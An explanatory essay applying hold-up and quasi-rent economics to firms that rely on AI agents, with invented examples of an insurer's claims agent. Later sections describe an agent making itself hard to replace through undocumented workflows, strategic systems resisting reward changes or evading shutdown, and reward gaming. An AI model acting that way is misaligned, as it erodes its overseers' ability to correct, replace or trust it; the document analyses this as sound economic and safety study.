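# Appropriable quasi-rents captured by an AI agent

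## What is an appropriable quasi-rent, and who takes it in the standard theory?

An appropriable quasi-rent is the part of the value of a business relationship that one side can take without the other side leaving for its next best option. The term comes from the economics of the firm, where it helps to explain why companies buy some of the equipment and suppliers they depend on and rent or hire the rest. It matters when a party has spent money that pays off only while it keeps dealing with one partner. The partner can then press for better terms, and the party that spent the money may be better off accepting them than leaving.

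A firm that deploys an AI agent (an AI system that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal) can get into the same position when it rebuilds its procedures around the agent, retrains its staff and lets its older way of doing the work lapse. Economists built their theory for people and companies that bargain over money, though, and few writers have asked how much of it still applies when a firm depends on an AI agent with goals of its own.

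A *specific investment* is spending that is worth much more inside one relationship than outside it. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, give the example of dies that stamp body parts for one model of Ford. Ford needs them, and hardly anyone else has a use for them. A *quasi-rent* is what an asset earns above its salvage value once it is in place. An *incomplete contract* leaves some future events or aspects of quality open. Nearly every contract is incomplete in practice because, as Bresnahan and Levin (2012) put it in their review of the field, *Vertical Integration and Market Structure*, parties can plan for some contingencies but not all. *Renegotiation* is an open demand or offer to change the agreed terms. *Hold-up* is taking appropriable quasi-rent after the other side has made a specific investment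 it cannot recover.

### The printing press

Klein and colleagues explain the idea with a printing press. Party A owns and runs the press, and publisher B pays A $5,500 a day for printing. A breaks even, because running the press costs $1,500 a day and paying off its purchase price costs another $4,000. If A moved the press elsewhere, it would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day. A second publisher, C, could use the press where it stands but would pay at most $3,500 a day.

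| What A does with the press | Daily payment | Left after running costs |
|---|---|---|
| Prints for B at the agreed rate | $5,500 | $4,000 |
| Prints for C | $3,500 | $2,000 |
| Moves the press elsewhere | – | $1,000 |

The quasi-rent is B's rate of $5,500 less $1,500 in running costs and $1,000 in salvage value, or $3,000 a day. Only $2,000 of it is appropriable, because C offers $3,500. Suppose B announces that he will now pay only $3,600. A can refuse and print for C, which leaves $2,000 after running costs, or accept and keep $2,100, so A accepts. A is now $1,900 a day short of covering the purchase price, but that money is gone whatever A does, so it doesn't affect the choice. Without C, B could have pushed the rate down to about $2,500 before A preferred to remove the press for salvage, and the whole $3,000 would have been appropriable.

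Klein and colleagues give no formula, but their arithmetic implies one. Let R be the agreed rate, K the running cost, S the salvage value and O the best rival offer on the spot. The quasi-rent is R − K − S, and the appropriable part is R minus whichever is larger, O or K + S. A better rival offer shrinks the appropriable part, so if C were willing to pay $5,400, B could appropriate only $100.

Klein and colleagues distinguish appropriable quasi-rents from monopoly rents, because a quasi-rent can arise in a market that anyone is free to enter. Even if the city has dozens of publishers and dozens of printers, B has power over A because the press is costly to move once A has bolted it to the floor. Conversely, if the law keeps competitors out, the owner of an asset that can be moved anywhere without loss can earn a monopoly rent but no quasi-rent. A quasi-rent is also different from profit.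 A was only breaking even at $5,500. The $3,000 looks like a surplus after the purchase, but before the purchase it was part of the return that made the press worth buying.

So far the publisher, B, has captured the quasi-rent. Klein and colleagues think the opposite case may be more realistic. A newspaper that cannot print tonight loses tonight's sales, so if B has no other press quickly available, A can demand more than $5,500, perhaps by claiming breakdowns or heavy maintenance. The most A can demand depends on what B would lose before finding another printer, not on A's costs. A firm that has adapted itself to an AI agent is in roughly B's position, because it cannot do without the service at short notice.

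The contract prevents less of this than one might expect, even though it fixes the rate. Some aspects of quality are too costly to write down, so A can deliver less for the same money. Even where the terms are clear, A can threaten to pull out the press in the middle of a lawsuit. The threat is illegal but still credible, because a newspaper cannot wait for the court.

### How many bidders become one

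At first, A could have signed with another publisher, and B could have hired another printer. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, calls what happens next the "fundamental transformation". Many qualified suppliers bid for the work and one wins. The winner, the buyer or both then make durable investments specific to this relationship. When the contract comes up for renewal, the losing bidders are still there but can no longer compete on equal terms, because switching would throw away the value of those investments. A competitive market has become a relationship between two parties, even though the number of firms in the industry is the same.

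In this account, dependence comes from specific investment rather than from the passage of time. Williamson points out that where nobody has made a specific investment, the original winning bidder may go on supplying for many years, but only because it keeps matching its rivals' bids. A long relationship is therefore poor evidence of dependence.

Much of the investment that matters never appears in a capital budget. Staff on both sides learn by doing, develop a shared shorthand, and come to trust particular people. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) repeats the point that some specificity is visible from the outset and some grows while the parties carry out the contract. A buyer can therefore become dependent on a supplier without having decided to.

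Williamson also assumes that people have limited foresight, so their contracts have gaps, and that some are opportunistic, meaning they pursue their own interest with guile. He assumes only that some people behave this way some of the time, and that others cannot easily tell in advance which ones. If no one were opportunistic, a general promise to act in good faith would fill every gap in the contract. Because some people are, each change in circumstances gives the two sides a reason to haggle over who gets the gain, and some useful changes are never proposed because the side that thought of them expects to lose the benefit.

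### Why the threat alone does damage

If B takes $2,000 a day from A, the money changes hands and society is no poorer. Society loses when A expects this and does not invest. A press costs A $5,500 a day, counting its purchase price, so an A who expects B to cut the rate to $3,500 will not buy it, although B values the printing at $5,500 or more. Economists call this underinvestment. If A thinks a cut is possible but not certain, A may still buy the press if the contract rate is higher. For example, if A put the chance of a cut to $3,500 at one half (an invented figure), A would need a contract rate of $7,500 to break even on average. Ronald Coase, the economist whose 1937 article first asked why firms exist, had seen this as an undergraduate. *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (Coase 2000) reprints a 1932 letter in which he reasoned that a supplier with specialised machinery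 and one customer must pay a higher rate of interest on its capital, because the customer might force down the price.

The other precautions also use up real resources. Klein and colleagues mention standby facilities that a publisher would otherwise not find worth having, larger inventories, and above all less specific equipment, which does the job worse but keeps its owner from being "locked in".

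Klein and colleagues compare two ways the parties can guard against appropriation. One is a long-term contract, backed by the courts or by the prospect of future business. A supplier who earns a steady premium above cost, or who has posted a bond, stands to lose money by cheating. The other is to put both assets under one owner. If the newspaper owns its press, the rate that the printing department charges the editorial department is an entry in the firm's own books, and nobody gains by forcing it up or down.

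Their prediction turns on how the costs of these answers grow. The more appropriable quasi-rent there is, the more a cheat stands to gain, and so the more the parties must spend on drafting, policing and premiums. The cost of owning and managing a press, they argue, has no systematic link with the amount at stake. That is an assumption, one they call reasonable and do not test. If it holds, the two assets should tend to come under one owner as the appropriable quasi-rent rises. They observe that newspaper publishers, who are always in a hurry, generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can send a manuscript to a printer anywhere in the country, generally do not. Californian farms supply a figure. In 1974 the operators fully owned 82% of fruit and nut tree farms and 25% of vegetable and melon farms, as one would expect if a person who plants an orchard on rented land has more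 to lose than one who plants lettuce. (Skills are harder, since nobody can buy a worker outright, and there Klein and colleagues fall back on contracts.)

### How well the prediction has fared

Williamson counted more than 800 empirical tests by 2006 and called the results "broadly corroborative", but as a founder of the approach he was not a neutral judge. Bresnahan and Levin agree that many studies find the expected correlation between specific assets and common ownership, but they are less sure what it proves. Researchers can rarely measure quasi-rents directly and use proxies instead, other differences between firms may explain the correlation, and very few studies check whether the firms that integrated saved anything. Power stations built beside a coal mine and designed to burn its coal are a very clear case of specificity. Some own the mine and others sign long contracts with it, and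 Bresnahan and Levin report little evidence that the owners do better. So the direction of the effect is fairly well supported, but its size is unknown.

The most famous case is less well supported. In 1919 General Motors signed a ten-year contract to buy substantially all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body at cost plus 17.6%. In the account that Benjamin Klein and colleagues gave, demand then rose steeply, GM came to think the price too high, and Fisher refused to put its plants beside GM's. By 1924, on this account, GM found the relationship intolerable, and in 1926 it completed a merger with Fisher. Klein later added that Fisher had a motive to use too much labour and to ship bodies over long distances, because the contract paid a percentage on costs.

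Coase went through the records and concluded that no hold-up had occurred. GM had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919 and bought the rest in 1926. Fisher built eight body plants between 1922 and 1925, each close to a GM plant. Fred Fisher sat on GM's executive committee from 1922, which would be surprising if he were exploiting the company. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, also found that the relationship rested on trust rather than the opportunism described in the standard account.

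Coase's point about GM's 60% stake is weak evidence because, as he explains, a voting trust kept GM from using its shares against the Fishers' wishes for five years. His list of plants is much stronger evidence, at least against the claim about distance. *Ben Klein's Reply to Coase* (Peter Klein, 2007) quotes Ben Klein's argument that Fisher did hold up GM, in 1922. By the time of that argument, according to Truth on the Market's *Klein v. Coase III* (2007), Coase was in effect accusing Ben Klein of inventing the story to fit the theory.

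Alfred Sloan, GM's president, testified that Fisher was unwilling to put its own capital into plants beside GM's. Such a plant is a specific investment, so Klein and colleagues would expect a supplier to hesitate to build one, whether or not either company ever held up the other. GM paid for at least one of the plants itself, which is the kind of contractual fix that businessmen had described to Coase in 1932. Fisher's reluctance to invest is better attested than the hold-up. Bresnahan and Levin conclude that all the rival accounts are consistent with the broad theory, which makes the theory hard to refute.

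### Two assumptions about the taker

Both sides of the Fisher Body debate agree on what a hold-up would have looked like, and both make two assumptions about it that may not hold for an AI agent.

In the standard theory, the taker is a contracting party. The press owner and the newspaper can each take quasi-rents from the other, but the press itself, which is the specific asset, takes nothing because it has no aims. This is why common ownership works as a remedy. Once the newspaper has bought the press, there is no separate owner left to take quasi-rents. An AI agent may be the specific asset and also have goals, in the thin sense that its conduct tends steadily towards some outcome. It signs no contract, and buying it does not remove it from the relationship.

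They also assume that the taker gains money through the price, either because B pays less than he agreed or because A charges more. Even in Klein's version of the Fisher story, the distant plants and surplus labour were profitable only because each extra dollar of cost carried a markup of 17.6%. An AI agent ordinarily receives no wage and sends no invoice, so it has no price to raise. Whatever it captured would have to come in kind, as wider discretion, more resources, more access or more autonomy.

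## Why does owning the AI system not settle the matter?

Buying the specific asset is enough when the asset is a press or a set of dies, but Klein and colleagues saw that employees are a harder case. If a firm rents a machine and the owner neglects the maintenance, suing him is slow and expensive. If the firm instead buys the machine and hires someone to maintain it, it can fire a careless employee. But that employee may be the only person who knows how to keep the machine running, and then he can cheat the firm much as the old owner did. Klein and colleagues treat this as incomplete integration, because the firm bought the machine but did not acquire the asset that mattered, the employee's skill, or *human capital*.

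An employer cannot own a worker, because the law forbids slavery, so economists call human capital *inalienable*. A worker can agree to use his skill for an employer, but he keeps the skill and can always withdraw it.

### A peach orchard at harvest

Klein and colleagues use a peach orchard to illustrate the problem. The ripe crop would sell for $400,000. The farmer has already spent $300,000 on it, and picking and transport would cost another $45,000 and $5,000. That would leave him $50,000, the normal return on his capital. The pickers then form a union that can keep other pickers out, and they refuse to work for less than $390,000.

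If the farmer refuses, the peaches rot and he gets nothing. If he accepts, he pays the pickers $390,000 and the carrier $5,000 and keeps $5,000, so like the owner of the printing press, he does better by accepting. But he needed $350,000 to cover his spending and his capital, so he is $345,000 short, which is the amount the union has gained over the ordinary wage.

This farmer already owns the orchard and the fruit, so there is nothing left for him to buy. The precautions that Klein and colleagues list all concern his dealings with the pickers. He can have a large family or neighbouring growers do the picking, though that is rarely the cheapest arrangement. He can also ask the union for a bond or pay it a steady premium, as a buyer might with any supplier. Even without these precautions, the union can take the crop only once, because a farmer who expects it to happen again will stop investing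 in peaches.

### What the owner of an asset can decide

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, asked why a self-interested supplier would behave any better once the buyer owns his firm and employs him. They answered that ownership changes who decides the matters that the contract leaves open. It doesn't change anyone's motives or give the buyer new information, since a buyer can audit an independent supplier just as thoroughly. For example, a contract between a publisher and a printer might fix the number of copies of a book but have no clause on a second print run. If a second run later becomes profitable, the owner of the press decides whether it happens. Grossman and Hart call this the *residual right of control*, and they virtually define ownership as the power to exercise it.

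In their model, two managers first make investments that no contract can specify, and later decide how to use their assets. By then they can see what needs doing and can bargain over it without cost, so they always decide efficiently. But a manager who owns an asset can refuse to let the other use it, and so gets a larger share of the gains. Because managers invest according to the share they expect, a supplier's manager has less reason to invest after the supplier is bought. The buyer can't credibly promise not to interfere, since residual rights are by definition those that nobody could list in advance. On this theory, one firm should buy another only if gaining control improves its own management more than losing control harms the other's.

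The theory is more favourable to buying an AI system than to buying a firm. An AI agent that works equally hard whether or not it owns anything has no ownership incentive to lose, so its owner gains control rights without reducing its effort. But those rights may not give the owner control in practice. When the owner of a printing press orders a second run, the press almost always prints one. An AI agent chooses its own steps, so it can end up deciding how to handle a case even when its owner has every right to make that decision.

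### Buying an organisation

Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, examined the same puzzle at Fisher Body. He reasoned that if only the dies and stamping machines had mattered, GM could have owned them and let Fisher use them. But much of the specific investment was in people's knowledge, which GM did not come to own by making the Fisher brothers employees. As employee managers, they could still have threatened to do part of the job worse. This argument does not depend on whether Fisher ever held GM up.

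Klein answers that GM bought an organisation. GM acquired the labour contracts of everyone at Fisher Body, and with them the workforce's collective knowledge of how to make car bodies. The organisation keeps that knowledge as individual employees come and go, and Klein compares it to "a big machine" that GM could own like any other. The purchase protected GM because large groups find it hard to collude. The Fisher brothers could not tell every employee to report to a different address on Monday morning. Klein adds that the protection fails if one or a few key employees hold the knowledge, because they could threaten to leave and take the organisation with them.

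Klein's reasoning has mixed implications for an AI agent. Suppose an insurer hands claims work once done by sixty people to a single AI agent, the claims agent (all figures about this agent are invented). The insurer was fairly safe from a joint threat by the sixty people, because each had their own life and career. It is less safe with sixty copies of the claims agent. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey of open questions for economists, that copies of one agent are likely to make the same mistakes, which then do not average out. The copies should also share any steady bias in their aims, so that would not average out either, and they would not need to collude to act on it. On the other hand, the key employee in Klein's account is dangerous because he can leave. The claims agent ordinarily cannot, so any power it has over the insurer must come from somewhere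 else.

### Formal and real authority

Information may be one reason that owning the AI system does not settle the matter. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the board may follow the top executives, who often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

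In their model, a principal hires an agent to find a project and carry it out. The possible projects look alike until someone studies them, and some are so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her. The agent's favourite is worth b to him, in perks, experience, career prospects or an easier life. If his favourite goes ahead, the principal gets αB on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well his aims suit hers. If her favourite goes ahead, he gets βb on average, and β works in the same way. The principal learns what all the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. Raising these probabilities costs them effort, gP(E) for her and gA(e) for him. When the principal keeps formal authority, the expected payoffs are:

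- for the principal, E·B + (1 − E)·e·αB − gP(E)
- for the agent, E·βb + (1 − E)·e·b − gA(e)

If the principal has studied the projects, she makes her own choice. Otherwise she accepts the agent's proposal, because it benefits her on average and her own choice would be a guess. The agent therefore decides with probability (1 − E)e, even though he has no right to decide.

The main trade-off is between the principal's control and the agent's initiative. The agent's marginal return to effort is (1 − E)b, so he puts less effort into studying the projects when the principal studies them more closely herself. Giving him the formal right to decide would increase his initiative but reduce her control, since she could no longer overrule him.

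Suppose the claims agent proposes rules for settling new kinds of claim. In this invented example, the best rule is worth $100,000 to the insurer, the agent's favoured rule is worth $60,000 on average, and the agent finds its favoured rule 90% of the time.

| Chance that supervisors study the question themselves | Share of questions the agent effectively decides | Insurer's expected gain, before the cost of supervision |
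|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | $54,000 |
| 20% | 72% | $63,200 |
| 50% | 45% | $77,000 |

Each extra ten points of supervision are worth $4,600 to the insurer, so it will stop adding supervision once the next ten points cost more than that. If the agent always found its favoured rule, ten points would be worth only $4,000. A more capable agent thus gives its owner less reason to check it, as long as its aims stay equally far from the owner's. On questions that nobody checks, the insurer accepts rules that fall $40,000 short of the best one, much as the farmer accepts $5,000 for his peaches.

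Aghion and Tirole list conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority, including urgent decisions and a superior responsible for too many activities. Both are likely with AI agents, which firms often deploy because they are fast and cheap to run in large numbers. Kolt (2025) uses agency law and economics to analyze AI agents in *Governing AI Agents* and doubts that conventional monitoring will be effective when agents make decisions that people cannot interpret, at a speed and scale that people cannot match.

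To keep the algebra simple, Aghion and Tirole also assume that their agent does not respond to money and earns a constant wage of zero, which describes an AI agent better than a manager. The trade-off with initiative may carry over less well. A manager who expects his boss to overrule him stops trying, but an ordinary claims agent has no obvious reason to do so. If it searches just as hard when supervisors check everything, then close supervision takes only the supervisors' time, and one of the reasons for leaving a subordinate alone disappears. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) suggest that the model could matter for a more advanced system that acts strategically, because such a system might have reason to withhold the information a person needs to step in. They call this part of their analysis speculative.

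### The owner's special powers

The owner of an AI system can copy, retrain, inspect or restrict it, restore an earlier version of it, or shut it down. An employer cannot do most of these things to a worker, so the argument so far has been wrong in one large respect to treat the AI agent much like an employee.

Suppose the pickers are machines running software that the farmer owns. He can copy the software onto more machines, so no one can keep other pickers out. If an update makes the machines work badly, he can restore last season's version. He can test them on a thousand simulated trees before the harvest, read records of what they did, and limit which gates they can open. They cannot strike in the ordinary sense, and they cannot take their skill to another orchard, because it is in files he holds. This removes almost everything that allowed the union to demand $390,000.

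In the standard theory, people bring their own preferences to the bargain and keep them whoever owns the assets. An owner who can retrain an AI agent can rewrite its goals, and so has no need to bargain with it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield start from this contrast. A human agent has his own interests and needs a reason to put the principal's first, whereas the designer of an AI system sets its goal, and developers can in theory override any difference between that goal and what people want. Hadfield and Koh make a similar point about effort. Most people dislike work, but a designer might be able to give an AI agent a reward that leaves it no reason to shirk, and the firm would then need no monitoring or enforcement.

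Not every firm that deploys an agent has all these powers. A firm that runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can modify it as it likes. A firm that rents access from a developer can restrict its own agent or stop using it, but can retrain the model only as far as the developer allows. It may also be unable to keep an old version.

If a firm can shut down, copy, restore and restrict its AI agent, it has a nearly complete defense when the agent's only leverage is the threat to leave. These powers help less in other situations. A farmer who switches off his machines on the day the peaches ripen still loses the crop, unless he has another way to pick it. Copying the agent copies its faults. Restoring an earlier version helps only if that version was sound and the owner knows roughly when the trouble started. Restricting the agent also removes some of the freedom that made it useful.

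Retraining can have unintended effects. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to put security flaws into the code it wrote. The model did so, but it also suggested hiring an assassin to a user who complained of marital trouble, which it had not done before the training. Engineers train these systems rather than writing out their rules, so even the developer has no list of the agent's goals to read and correct. Hadfield and Koh conclude that although AI agents are optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

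All six powers are also limited because they are formal authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense. The insurer can withdraw the claims agent's settlement rule at any moment, but it has no reason to if it does not know that the rule is costing it $40,000. Owning the system makes this easier to find out, because the insurer can run two versions on the same claims and compare the results. Grossman and Hart did not allow for this when they assumed that ownership reveals nothing new. However, the comparison only shows that the versions differ, and someone still has to judge which result was better. An insurer that kept some experienced claims handlers can do that far more cheaply than one that let them all go.

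### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

If retraining worked perfectly, the agent would have exactly its owner's goals and no reason to take anything at the owner's expense. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why an owner should not count on this. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, the designer writes a reward function that assigns a value to every action in every situation. Its counterpart in economics is the *complete contingent contract*, which would specify an agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Economists consider such contracts routinely impossible to write.

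Rewards are incomplete for the same reasons contracts are. Designers cannot foresee every situation, and at some point they decide that trying to foresee more is not worth the effort. Engineers do not know how to express some of the things people care about as a reward, just as courts cannot verify some contract terms. When OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle around the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard misspecified rewards as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

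The owner of an AI system has much more control over the terms of its work than an employer has over a worker's, but gets less help with situations that nobody thought of. Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day there is a vase in her path. Her contract has no clause about vases, but she walks around the vase because she knows that she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and she would be embarrassed to break it. Law and custom fill the gap in her contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that no robust solution to the alignment problem (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want) will work without outside norms of this kind.

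The theory of ownership itself suggests that owning the AI system is not enough. If the agent's decisions that can't be written into a contract matter more than the principal's, the standard advice is to sell the business to the agent, so that he bears the consequences. For AI, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's equivalent is to give the system a reward that reflects everything the business gains and loses. The claims agent's reward would then count lawsuits and lost customers as well as the number of claims it closes. This reward would be a better fit but still incomplete.

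Any gap between an AI system's reward and what people want creates a conflict of interest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system *weakly strategic* if it pursues its own reward even where that reduces value for the owner, but does not resist correction. A *strongly strategic* system might resist changes to its reward, manipulate people or evade shutdown, so the hold-up problem returns even though the owner has full title. When a contract with a person turns out to require the wrong action, the principal may have to pay the other party to change it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an owner might likewise have to "buy out" a strongly strategic system before it would accept a better reward function. The original reward would set the terms of that deal and could give the system a reason to increase in advance what it could extract.

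In 2018 they were not sure that such systems would ever exist, and they mentioned one possible safeguard. An agent that is uncertain what its reward should be may welcome correction, because correction gives it information about that reward. In 2025 Hadfield and Koh still ask whether AI agents will allow people to alter their preferences, and they cite experiments in which some models resisted.

Hadfield and Koh also report doubts about whether today's language models have settled preferences. Some experiments have found that the models choose as if maximising a consistent set of preferences, while other work disputes that these preferences are stable or that developers can reliably steer them. An agent with unstable preferences would be bad at capturing quasi-rents, because its conduct would not tend in one direction for long. It would also be difficult to own, because the insurer could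 not assume that the agent it tested last month would behave the same way today.

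## How does the surplus arise, and can the agent enlarge it?

An insurer can own its claims agent outright and still find it expensive to replace, partly because of the memory the agent has built up on the job. After a year of handling claims, the agent may have stored notes on which garages inflate their estimates, how the firm treats a late claim from a long-standing customer, and which exceptions the legal department allows. A new agent would start without these notes, or with notes that the old agent wrote for its own use.

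The agent also has links to other systems, such as the policy database and the payment system, and somebody has to rebuild and test each link for a replacement. In *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, Klotz (2026) asks whether firms should now write their own software with AI tools instead of buying it. He names several things that tie a customer to a software supplier, including proprietary data formats, dependence on the supplier's programming interfaces, and company routines that have formed around one product. He argues that AI features that adapt to a particular customer make leaving even harder. Klotz is writing about suppliers, but the same ties make an agent harder to replace, whoever sold it.

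Firms also reorganise their work around the agent. Suppose the insurer once had separate desks for intake, assessment and payment, and now has eight people who look only at the claims the agent refers to them. A rival agent that referred different claims, or more of them, would force the insurer to reorganise again. The staff also lose skills they no longer use, and new recruits never learn them. Klotz warns that a firm that always buys its software may end up without the skills to judge the alternatives or switch to one.

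He also thinks that relying on an AI provider generally binds a firm less tightly than relying on a finished application, because several providers offer comparable systems and the firm can keep using code it owns when it changes provider. This applies to the claims agent only to the extent that its notes and rules are stored in files that another system can use.

### What the insurer would lose by switching

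Suppose the claims agent nets the insurer $15,000 a month, and the best rival would net $14,000 a month once it was running. Installing any agent costs $96,000, including connecting it, testing it on old claims and retraining the staff. If the insurer expects to use an agent for 24 months, that is $4,000 a month, ignoring interest. Replacing the claims agent is therefore worth $10,000 a month to the insurer, which is $5,000 less than keeping it. This difference is the appropriable quasi-rent. If the agent's conduct cost the insurer $4,900 a month, the insurer would still do better to keep it.

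Before the insurer chose an agent, both candidates needed installing, so the claims agent was worth $11,000 a month and its rival $10,000. Choosing the rival would have lost the insurer only $1,000 a month. The other $4,000 of the surplus arose once the insurer had paid for one installation and would have had to pay for a second to switch. This is a small example of Williamson's fundamental transformation, and the agent did nothing to cause it.

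The quasi-rent depends heavily on how long the insurer expects to keep a replacement. Spread over 12 months, the installation costs $8,000 a month and the quasi-rent is $9,000 a month. Over 48 months, the installation costs $2,000 a month and the quasi-rent is $3,000. So rapid progress in AI reduces the firm's dependence by producing better rivals, but also increases it by shortening the useful life of whatever the firm installs next, which makes leaving more expensive.

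### Growth through use and growth through the agent's choices

The quasi-rent can grow just from the agent doing its job. Suppose the agent's notes make it better at handling this insurer's particular claims, so that it nets the insurer $16,000 a month. The rival is no better than before, so the quasi-rent rises to $6,000. The insurer is $1,000 a month better off as long as it keeps the gain.

An AI agent also makes choices that affect how hard it is to replace. It can write its settlement rules in plain language where the staff will find them, or leave them scattered through its own notes. It can use the insurer's standard tools or build its own programs. An instruction to settle claims quickly doesn't determine any of these choices. If the agent consistently acts in ways that promote some outcome, and a replacement would serve that outcome less well, the agent has a reason to choose the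 options that make it harder to replace.

Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, apply the same reasoning to company managers. A manager who wants to keep his job should choose investments that are worth more under him than under anyone else, which they call manager-specific. A chief executive who knows railroads, for example, will spend spare cash on upgrading the railroad even when the shareholders would gain more from a dividend, because the more money the firm has in railroads, the more it needs someone who is good at running them.

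In their model, the manager chooses how much to invest, I, at a cost of p per unit. The investment yields a profit of G(I) per unit of managerial ability, which rises with I, but more and more slowly. The manager has ability m in this line of business, and the best replacement has a lower ability, r. Nobody can sell the investment back, so a replacement must work with what the manager built.

- Value of the firm under the manager: m·G(I) − pI
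- Value of the firm under the replacement: r·G(I) − pI
- Gap between them: (m − r)·G(I)

The cost, pI, does not affect the gap because the firm has already spent it, whoever is in charge. The manager then negotiates his compensation with the board. A larger gap lets him ask for more, although his compensation rises by less than a dollar for each extra dollar of gap. At the level of investment that is best for the firm, a little more spending leaves the firm's value almost unchanged but still widens the gap, so the manager invests past that level.

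In an invented example, an investment of I million dollars yields profits, before subtracting its cost, of 20√I million dollars under the manager and 16√I million under the replacement. The manager can claim half the difference.

| Investment | Value under the manager | Value under the replacement | Gap | Manager's compensation | Left for shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
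| 144 | 96 | 48 | 48 | 24 | 72 |

An investment of 100 maximizes the firm's value, but the manager prefers to invest 144. Shareholders then lose 8, of which 4 is a fall in the firm's value and 4 is extra pay for the manager. Shleifer and Vishny treat the fall in value as real waste and the extra pay as a transfer, and they add that the waste can be enormous even when the transfer is small. Shareholders may also lose from an investment that raises the firm's value, if it gives the manager enough extra bargaining power.

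In the basic model, only the manager's own shareholding restrains him, because he bears part of any fall in value. Shleifer and Vishny expect that in practice a board or a hostile bidder would eventually step in. But the board often allows these investments because it knows too little to judge them or likes the manager's general strategy, and it negotiates with him only after the money has been spent.

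### How far the model fits an AI agent

Klein and colleagues expect too little specific investment, because a party investing its own money fears losing it. Shleifer and Vishny expect too much, because managers invest the shareholders' money. An AI agent is in the manager's position, since it works with its principal's budget, data and staff. An insurer worried about dependence might hold back from adapting itself to the agent, while the agent, wherever it has the choice, adapts the insurer more than is good for the insurer.

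Shleifer and Vishny leave open what managers ultimately want, such as wealth, fame or a comfortable office, since a manager needs a secure position to get any of these. The gains in their model include salary, perquisites such as company aircraft, pet projects and more latitude in setting strategy. An AI agent with no use for a salary could therefore still fit the model, provided that being replaced by another agent would harm its aims and that it acts with this in mind. Shleifer and Vishny assume the equivalent about managers, but it is a much bigger assumption about an AI agent.

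They extend the argument to anyone who values a job. A secretary can design a filing system that nobody else can follow, and a plant manager can always be in the middle of a project that only he can finish. The claims agent is more like these employees than like a railroad executive, because a secretary has no power over the investment budget and becomes hard to replace through ordinary decisions about how to do the work.

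Such a decision protects the person who makes it only if a successor cannot easily undo it. A manager gains a good deal of protection from a specialised plant that would sell only at a heavy loss, but little from hiring more workers, since his successor can dismiss them. Similarly, a year of claims records in a layout that only the agent can interpret gives the claims agent a lot of protection, while a setting that the insurer can reset in a minute gives it none.

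A manager can also become the person others trust. Shleifer and Vishny describe promises that rest on a manager's own reputation, so employees or suppliers may leave when he does. They report that Steven Spielberg threatened to stop making films with Warner if its chief executive, his friend Steve Ross, left. A claims agent might have unwritten understandings with garages about which estimates it accepts and how soon it pays. The garages would then have their own reasons to object to replacing it.

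The evidence for the model is indirect. Shleifer and Vishny cite studies in which companies lost market value when they announced acquisitions, especially companies that were already doing badly, whose managers had the most reason to fear dismissal. They concede that it would be extremely difficult to reject the alternative explanation that managers choose projects they enjoy. The same difficulty arises with an AI agent that builds elaborate workflows, because it may do so out of a habit from training rather than to avoid being replaced. But its owner can run two copies, tell only one that a replacement is coming, and compare what they build.

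### The only people who could repair the machines

An employee can gain this kind of power without spending any of the firm's money. The French sociologist Crozier argues in *O Fenômeno Burocrático* (the Portuguese edition of his 1963 book) that a person's power in an organisation depends on how unpredictable his conduct is and whether he controls an uncertainty that matters to everyone's goals. People therefore tend to make themselves indispensable and keep their working arrangements secret.

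Crozier's best-known case is the French state tobacco monopoly, which made Gauloises and Gitanes cigarettes in fourteen factories. *L'analyse stratégique crozérienne et la nouvelle approche des intérêts* (Kuty, 1997) recounts that central rules covered output targets, hiring, and who moved to which machine when a colleague was absent, which left local managers very little to decide. Each workshop had a head, about a dozen maintenance workers, and between 60 and 120 production workers. Going by the rules alone, one would have expected little conflict.

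But machines broke down, and no central rule governed how the maintenance workers repaired them. Only the maintenance workers had the right to make repairs. Some workshop heads might have been just as able, but the maintenance workers objected vigorously and cited the rulebook. Production workers lost pay when output fell below 85% of the target, whatever the cause, so a slow repair cost them money. The workshop heads had formal authority, but the maintenance workers had much of the real authority. Kuty quotes the phrase that made the study famous, that the maintenance workers "have the power in the factory".

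The tobacco monopoly created part of this power by giving the maintenance workers the exclusive right to make repairs. The workers added to it by hiding the machines' plans and teaching one another the tricks of the trade on the job, so a manager who wanted to open repairs to others would have found that nobody else knew how to do them. An AI agent's power could arise in the same two ways. The firm gives the agent sole charge of a task, and the agent's way of working then determines whether anyone else could take it over.

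Kuty also explains that the more closely the rules covered everything else, the more the one small gap in them mattered. An insurer that writes detailed rules for ordinary claims and leaves unusual ones to its agent may create a similar gap.

The maintenance workers' control of repairs does not explain all of their power, because they also led the trade union and were men in a workforce where four-fifths of the production workers were women. They were people with a shared interest and a shared memory of past disputes, so their case does not show whether an AI agent would protect its position in the same way.

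### What undocumented workflows add

Suppose the claims agent builds up several hundred small programs and routing rules over a year and writes down almost none of them. One sends water damage claims from older buildings to a particular assessor, and another holds back payments to a garage whose invoices once went astray. A replacement would have to discover each of these, often when something went wrong. Moving to a new agent now costs $144,000, or $6,000 a month, so replacing the claims agent is worth only $8,000 a month and the quasi-rent is $7,000.

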